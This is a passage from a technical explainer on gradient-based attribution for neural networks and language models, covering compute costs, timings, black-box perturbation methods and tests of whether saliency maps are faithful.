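operations. This leaves out the part of attention that grows with the square of the length. In a model shaped like Llama-3.1-8B it would add about 7% here, but it would equal the rest of the computation at about 60,000 tokens.

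A language model writes one token at a time, and each token is a prediction of its own. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) accordingly treats every step as a separate classification with its own set of scores. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) explains the answer as a whole, through the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{500} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

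This sum is a single number, so computing its gradient takes one backward pass, or about $7 \times 10^{13}$ further operations. Explaining each token separately takes 500 backward passes. Each pass covers the prompt and the part of the answer already written, about 4,250 tokens on average. The total is about $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or some 470 times as many as the forward pass.

The last column of the table assumes a graphics card that completes $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second.

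| Explanation | Operations | Forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer, one gradient | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2 | 0.7 seconds |
| 25 sentences, one gradient each | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 25 | 9 seconds |
| 500 tokens, one gradient each | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 470 | 3 minutes |
| 500 tokens, 50 gradients each | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 24,000 | 2.4 hours |

Checkpointing increases these figures, most of all when tokens are explained separately. If the program discards the activations, it has to recompute them for every backward pass, so explaining 500 tokens takes about 940 forward passes instead of 470.

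The gradient of the whole answer is far quicker to compute, but it loses some information because a word in the prompt can make one token of the answer more likely and another less likely, and the two effects cancel in the sum. Uncertain tokens also dominate the sum, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1. That may be an advantage, since there is little need to explain why the model completed a common phrase in the usual way.

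Neither approach captures the indirect effects of a prompt. If the prompt leads the model to write "Paris", and "Paris" then leads it to write "France", the gradient for "France" holds "Paris" fixed. To follow the whole chain, an analyst has to explain each token separately and include the answer's earlier tokens as inputs.

Explaining a few chosen tokens or sentences is a good compromise for many purposes. If the model answers "The contract is not valid" and then gives several paragraphs of reasons, the reader may need only one gradient, the one for "not".

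### Measured times

Huang and Chan (2026) timed several methods on Llama-3.1-8B in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They used Inseq, an open-source toolkit for explaining models that generate text, and a graphics card with 48 GB of memory.

| Method | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 |
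| ReAGent | 17.5 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.2 |

ReAGent and Value Zeroing are perturbation methods. ReAGent replaces words with plausible alternatives from a second language model, and Value Zeroing sets the internal representation of one token at a time to zero. Integrated Gradients used 16 steps but took only ten times as long as a single gradient, probably because the program ran eight steps at once. Huang and Chan chose these settings partly to save memory. They also ran experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model on a single 80 GB card, after compressing the model's weights to four bits each.

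Small computations added up quickly in a study of brain activity by Proietti and colleagues, who used Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, mostly on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Gradient times input took 23 minutes to explain the next-word predictions of Llama-3.2-1B for one chapter of a Harry Potter book, and 38 hours to explain how the same model predicts brain activity for that chapter. Each prediction of brain activity uses several passages of 640 words, and the researchers repeated the analysis for three layers of the model and eight readers. Over all models and both data sets, gradient times input alone took about 1,890 hours on an H100, a graphics card for data centres.

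Those totals are a poor basis for comparing methods. Integrated Gradients needs many gradients per explanation, but it took only 1,148 hours, partly because the researchers ran it on fewer tasks. The memory figures are also hard to interpret. For gradient times input on the Harry Potter data, the reported peak for a model with 7 billion parameters is 2.67 GB, which is less than its weights would occupy at four bits each.

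Methods that use curvature are even slower on long texts. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which adds second derivatives to its scores, took 1,230 seconds for 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens. Splitting each text into overlapping windows reduced this to 690 seconds, and the explanations did only slightly worse on a test that removes the highest-scoring words. But a window can't show the effect of a sentence outside it, such as a definition on the first page of a contract that may determine the meaning of a clause on the last.

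### Models without access to gradients

Many companies offer their language models only through an interface that accepts text and returns text. Users of these models can't compute gradients, because a backward pass needs the weights and activations. Huang and Chan list this as a limitation of their gradient-based method, which works only with open models.

When a company returns scores for loan applications, a user can estimate the gradient with finite differences, for example by raising the income by one euro and comparing the scores. Text can't be changed in such small steps. Changing "good" to "great" replaces one embedding vector with another, and the interface doesn't let users submit a vector between them. They can only delete or replace words and observe how the answer changes, which measures the effect of a large change instead of a local slope.

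Deleting each of the prompt's 4,000 tokens in turn takes 4,001 runs, including one for the original text. Grouping the tokens into 200 sentences reduces this to 201 runs, or about 900,000 tokens to pay for. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) tries to use fewer runs with a bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of trials among many options and uses the results so far to decide what to try next. The algorithm chooses which parts of the context to remove, based only on the model's responses.

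These methods work best if the interface reports the probability of the original answer after each change. If it returns only new text, the user has to judge how much two answers differ, and may need to run each version several times because the model's output is partly random.

One could also compute gradients on an open model that gives similar answers. But as with the Parzen imitation, similar answers don't guarantee similar gradients, so the scores would explain only the open model.

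Perturbation can be faster than gradients for long answers. If the interface reports the probability of every token in a given answer, each run shows how deleting one sentence affects all 500 tokens, so the 201 runs give a score for every pair of prompt sentence and answer token. Gradients would take about 470 forward passes to explain the same 500 tokens separately, though they would score each of the prompt's 4,000 tokens instead of its 200 sentences.

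## Testing whether the scores explain the prediction

Even a correctly computed gradient can be a poor explanation. The main objection to sensitivity analysis is that a gradient explains a change in the output, not the output itself. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with a photograph of a rooster behind some yellow flowers, which a network classifies correctly. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and raise its score, so they argue that a sensitivity map would highlight the flowers, even though the evidence for a rooster is its red comb and wattle.

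The example is an argument rather than a measurement, and it is slightly overstated. Painting in the hidden parts of a bird changes many pixels by a large amount, while a gradient describes only very small changes. The comb could also get a high sensitivity score, because altering it would lower the rooster's score and most maps show absolute values. Still, the example shows that a bright pixel in such a map may support the prediction or count against it.

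The gradient identifies, by definition, which small change to the input would move the output most. A refused loan applicant may want to know exactly that, but a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led a network to report a tumour needs a different explanation. A test of explanations can be fair to the gradient only if it measures how small changes to the input affect the output.

### A rival that divides up the output

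Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) addresses the doctor's question. It starts with the value of the output and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit $k$ divides its share $R_k$ among the units $j$ that feed into it, in proportion to their activation times the weight of the connection:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i x_i w_{ik}}\, R_k$$

The shares in every layer add up to the output. In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The calculation requires about as much work as computing a gradient.

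The two methods can disagree even about the sign of a score. At $(3, 2)$, the earlier example network has an output of 10.5 and a gradient of $(5.5, 7)$, so a small increase in $x_2$ raises the output more than an equal increase in $x_1$. LRP assigns about 11.0 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$, which suggests that $x_2$ has slightly reduced the output. But setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output to 9, so LRP can also misrepresent a feature's contribution.

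### Deleting the highest-scoring features

Samek and colleagues compared the two methods with a deletion test. They ranked the features by score, replaced the highest-ranked ones first, and recorded the model's output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the explanation is supposed to be.

The image experiment used the classifier GoogleNet and 5,040 photographs from ImageNet. Each step replaced a patch of 9 × 9 pixels with random values. The text experiment used a network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic, and deleted words from 4,154 posts by setting their inputs to zero. In both experiments, performance fell faster with LRP's ranking than with sensitivity analysis's ranking.

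Samek and Müller helped invent LRP, so they were testing their own method. But Müller also co-wrote the 2010 paper on explanation vectors, so he helped develop both methods.

A more serious problem is that the test is biased towards methods that measure contributions. Replacing a whole patch with random values is a large change, and a gradient measures only the effect of small ones. The result is therefore good evidence that LRP is better at finding what a prediction depends on, but weak evidence about which method better identifies the small changes that matter.

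Deletion also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. A network may misclassify a photograph full of random patches even if the patches cover nothing important. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was still there, but the original network couldn't classify the damaged photographs accurately.

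Another test used an artificial data set with 16 features, of which only four were informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when the uninformative features were removed first, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove and retrain (ROAR). It scores the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring ones with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network does badly, the removed pixels probably contained information that the others lacked.

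The table shows the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels, averaged over five new networks. Lower accuracy is better. Birdsnap contains photographs of bird species, and Food 101 contains photographs of dishes.

| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| At random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
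| Plain gradient, with signs | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |

The plain gradient did worse than chance on all three data sets. It ranked pixels by their signed derivatives, so it removed those with large positive values and kept those with large negative ones. Squaring the derivatives made it slightly better than chance. Saliency maps use absolute values, which give the same ranking as squares, so the signed result doesn't apply directly to them.

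SmoothGrad-Squared adds noise to 15 copies of an image, squares their gradients and averages the squares. Ordinary SmoothGrad averages the gradients without squaring them and takes as much computation. But on Birdsnap, removing pixels according to its scores left accuracy at 65.0%, almost as high as with none removed.

ROAR has its own weakness, because its results depend heavily on the shape of the removed area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, new version presented in 2026), Song, Cha and Seo compared two ways of removing 90% of each bird photograph at random, neither of which uses the original network. A retrained network had an accuracy of 61.95% when scattered pixels were removed, but 5.33% when a single rectangle was removed. The pixels around a missing one still show much the same colours, whereas a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

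Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several explanation methods. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. On ROAD, a variant meant to correct some of ROAR's faults, blurring improved the average score in 78 of 81.

They also give a simple case in which a worthless explanation scores better than a faithful one. Suppose an image has two pixels and its label is always the value of the first. A faithful explanation ranks the second pixel highest whenever the network relies on it, and removing that pixel leaves the label readable. An explanation that always ranks the first pixel highest, whatever the network does, gets a better score because removing that pixel always makes the label unreadable.

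ROAR therefore measures which pixels carry information about the label in the data, and these may differ from the pixels one particular network uses. The test puts the plain gradient's scattered maps at a disadvantage, and SmoothGrad-Squared may do well partly because of the shape of its maps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the method tended to remove whole objects.

### Randomising the network

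An explanation of a trained network should change if what the network has learned is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps do in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through 17 blocks of layers. After each stage they compared the new maps with the originals. In a second version they randomised only one layer at a time.

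The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same even when the network had learned nothing.

With gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores soon bore no relation to the original signs, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so the maps still resemble the input image. A person who looked only at the maps could easily have missed the change. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the experiment with eight methods and found that every method that leaves the back-propagated gradients unmodified responded to the randomisation.

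Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of small images of digits and clothes. They trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels and compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. The plain gradient passed this test too.

Passing is a minimum requirement. A program that used the weights to seed a random-number generator would also produce a new map for every network, and its maps would be useless. A gradient map can also pass even if some of what it shows doesn't come from training. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a single convolutional layer can make edges stand out even with random weights. The derivative for a pixel depends on which nearby units are on, and that pattern differs between an edge and a uniform area.

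### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the representation of the input without changing the network's behaviour. One network read images of digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and another read the same images with values from −1 to 0. They adjusted the biases in the second network's first layer to cancel the shift. If $m$ is the shift and $w$ holds a unit's weights, the new bias is

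$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{\top} m$$

Both networks then have the same activations and outputs. Their weights and the slopes of their activation functions are also the same, so the plain gradient passes the test.

Gradient times input fails because its scores depend on where zero lies on the input scale. LRP and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline also fail. Integrated Gradients passes for a uniform shift when the baseline is a black image, because that baseline shifts with the data. Kindermans and colleagues then added a chequered pattern to every image and made the pattern appear in the Integrated Gradients maps.

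They add that the gradient may give different maps for two networks with different weights, even if both make the same predictions. This can happen when the networks have only their labels in common, or have the same probabilities but different logits. If the output under study is the same in both networks for every input, its derivatives are the same too.

The test covers shifts only. A change of scale would alter the plain gradient, as it did with metres and millimetres.

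### Changing the map without changing the prediction

The plain gradient is much more vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed that two similar images with the same predicted label can have very different maps. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes one such experiment, which used the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and the related method DeepLIFT. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. In all three examples, the predicted label stayed the same, but the highest scores moved to parts of the image that no person would consider important.

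*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, also from 2019, presents an algorithm that changes an image almost invisibly so that the explanation matches any chosen target map while the network's output stays the same.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces this to the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient, which also make saliency maps noisy. In the example network, moving from $(2, 1.49)$ to $(2, 1.51)$ crosses the kink but changes the output only from 1.53 to 1.57. An attacker can look for the jumps that change the map most.

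These maps are arguably correct, since the network's slope is different at the altered input. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* accordingly traces the problem to the network itself and doesn't conclude that explanations are meaningless. This is a good defence of the calculation, but it doesn't help an auditor who relies on the map, because someone with an interest in the result could choose an image that gives a harmless-looking explanation.

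Smoothing the explanation makes such attacks harder. The 2019 analysis shows that the amount a map can change depends on how strongly the network's output curves and how far the altered image is from the original. Averaging over noisy copies of the image reduces the effect of this curvature.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some explanation methods can be no better than guessing. The result applies only to methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means the same as it does for Integrated Gradients, except that the baseline can be a distribution of inputs instead of a single one. A method is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the same score as it would if its own function were the whole model. Integrated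 Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The theorem concerns a user who sees a feature's score and must decide between two descriptions of how the model responds near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". It requires three things:

- The feature varies continuously around the input.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question.
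- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks usually meet this condition.

In the worst case, the user's rates of correct answers for the two descriptions then add up to at most 1, the total a coin toss would give.

With a single feature, completeness forces the score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, whatever happens in between. Between the baseline 0 and the input $x = 2$, the function $x/2$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. A second function rises from 0 to 2 at $x = 1$ and then falls to 1 at $x = 2$. Integrated Gradients gives the feature a score of 1 for both, although raising the feature at the input increases the first output (gradient 0.5) and lowers the second (gradient −1).

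The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to determine whether an output responds to a feature, provided the changes are small enough and the derivative exists. But the gradient doesn't show how small the changes have to be. At $(2, 1.49)$ in the example network, raising $x_2$ by just 0.01 reaches the kink.

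The worst case might be rare among networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with five tabular data sets and three image data sets. They changed one feature (a single pixel, for images) by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its score had predicted the effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, including the plain gradient, which the theorem does not cover.

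*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines rankings of closely correlated features, such as income before and after tax. Equally accurate models can rely on different ones, so a single ranking for all the models that has to put one feature first must be wrong about some of them. The plain gradient can still correctly describe the network that made the decision. But if a bank retrains its network, the top feature may change even though the predictions are just as accurate.

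### Newer tests and language models

In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan starts from the idea that the parts of an image that most affect the prediction should also most affect the explanation. The test hides random combinations of image regions, recomputes the prediction and the explanation each time, and compares the regions that most changed the prediction with those that most changed the explanation. In one deer image, the prediction was most sensitive to the head and the front of the body. The plain gradient explanation was also sensitive to the neck and part of the background, while LRP's sensitivity was closest to the prediction's.

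This test is a questionable standard for the plain gradient. In a linear model, hiding a feature can change the prediction a lot, but the gradient stays the same because it consists of the model's weights. The gradient would therefore do badly on the test even though it describes the model perfectly.

Deletion remains a common test for language models, as in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. The objection about unfamiliar inputs applies here too, since a sentence without its most important words is often ungrammatical. The probability of the original answer may then fall as much because the grammar is broken as because evidence is missing. Deleting the same number of random words gives a rough idea of how much of the fall is due to broken grammar.

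Retraining a large model to test an explanation is impractical. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would take about as much computation as ten billion forward passes over a text of 4,500 tokens. Tests with known answers are more practical. For example, one can count how many of the attacker's words an explanation finds in the altered texts from *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*. But this count depends on the attacker's choice of words and may not apply to ordinary texts.

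### What the tests cost, and which to run first

Checking an explanation can take far more computation than producing it. The table gives estimates for one photograph, except for tests that train new networks, which evaluate a whole method.

| Test | What the program computes | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | One gradient | 2 |
| Input shift | Two gradients | 4 |
| Random weights, whole network at once | Two gradients | 4 |
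| Random weights, 17 stages | 18 gradients | 36 |
| Deletion in 100 steps | One gradient and 100 predictions | 102 |
| Search for a misleading image, 100 steps | The gradient of a map at each step | about 400 |
| Tan's test, 5,000 combinations of regions | A prediction and a gradient for each | about 10,000 |
| Random labels, on ImageNet | One new network | about 350 million |
| ROAR, on ImageNet | 25 new networks | about 9 billion |

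The last two rows assume that training goes through 1.28 million images 90 times and that each training step takes as much computation as three forward passes. To test one method, ROAR trains five networks at each of five levels of removal, or 25 in total. Training them would take more than two and a half years at 0.01 seconds per forward pass without batching. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three data sets, both removing and keeping the highest-scoring pixels, so they trained 2,700 networks.

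The most direct alternative to an explanation method is to run the model many times. Assuming a limit on how steep the model can be, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs are enough to tell, with over 90% reliability, whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move an output by more than 1%. Under the same conditions, their formula gives only five runs for a single feature. The number of runs grows exponentially with how many features change together, so direct testing is practical for a few features that matter to the user, but not for a whole image.

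Someone who needs to check a single explanation can leave out the expensive tests and work in this order:

1. **Decide what the explanation is for.** If the question is what the prediction depends on, or what a large change would do, a gradient is the wrong tool and no test will fix that.
2. **Check the calculation** with a finite-difference test along a random direction, which takes two forward passes.
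3. **Randomise the weights** and compute the gradient again, which takes two more. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what the network learned.
4. **Add a little noise.** Ten noisy copies take 20 forward passes and reveal whether the highest-scoring features stay the same.
5. **Change the highest-scoring features by a realistic amount** and run the network again. Then do the same with ten random groups of features of the same size and shape. If the random groups have just as much effect, the scores are of little use for changes of that size. This takes 11 forward passes.

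The whole sequence takes 35 forward passes, or about a third of a second for the photograph.
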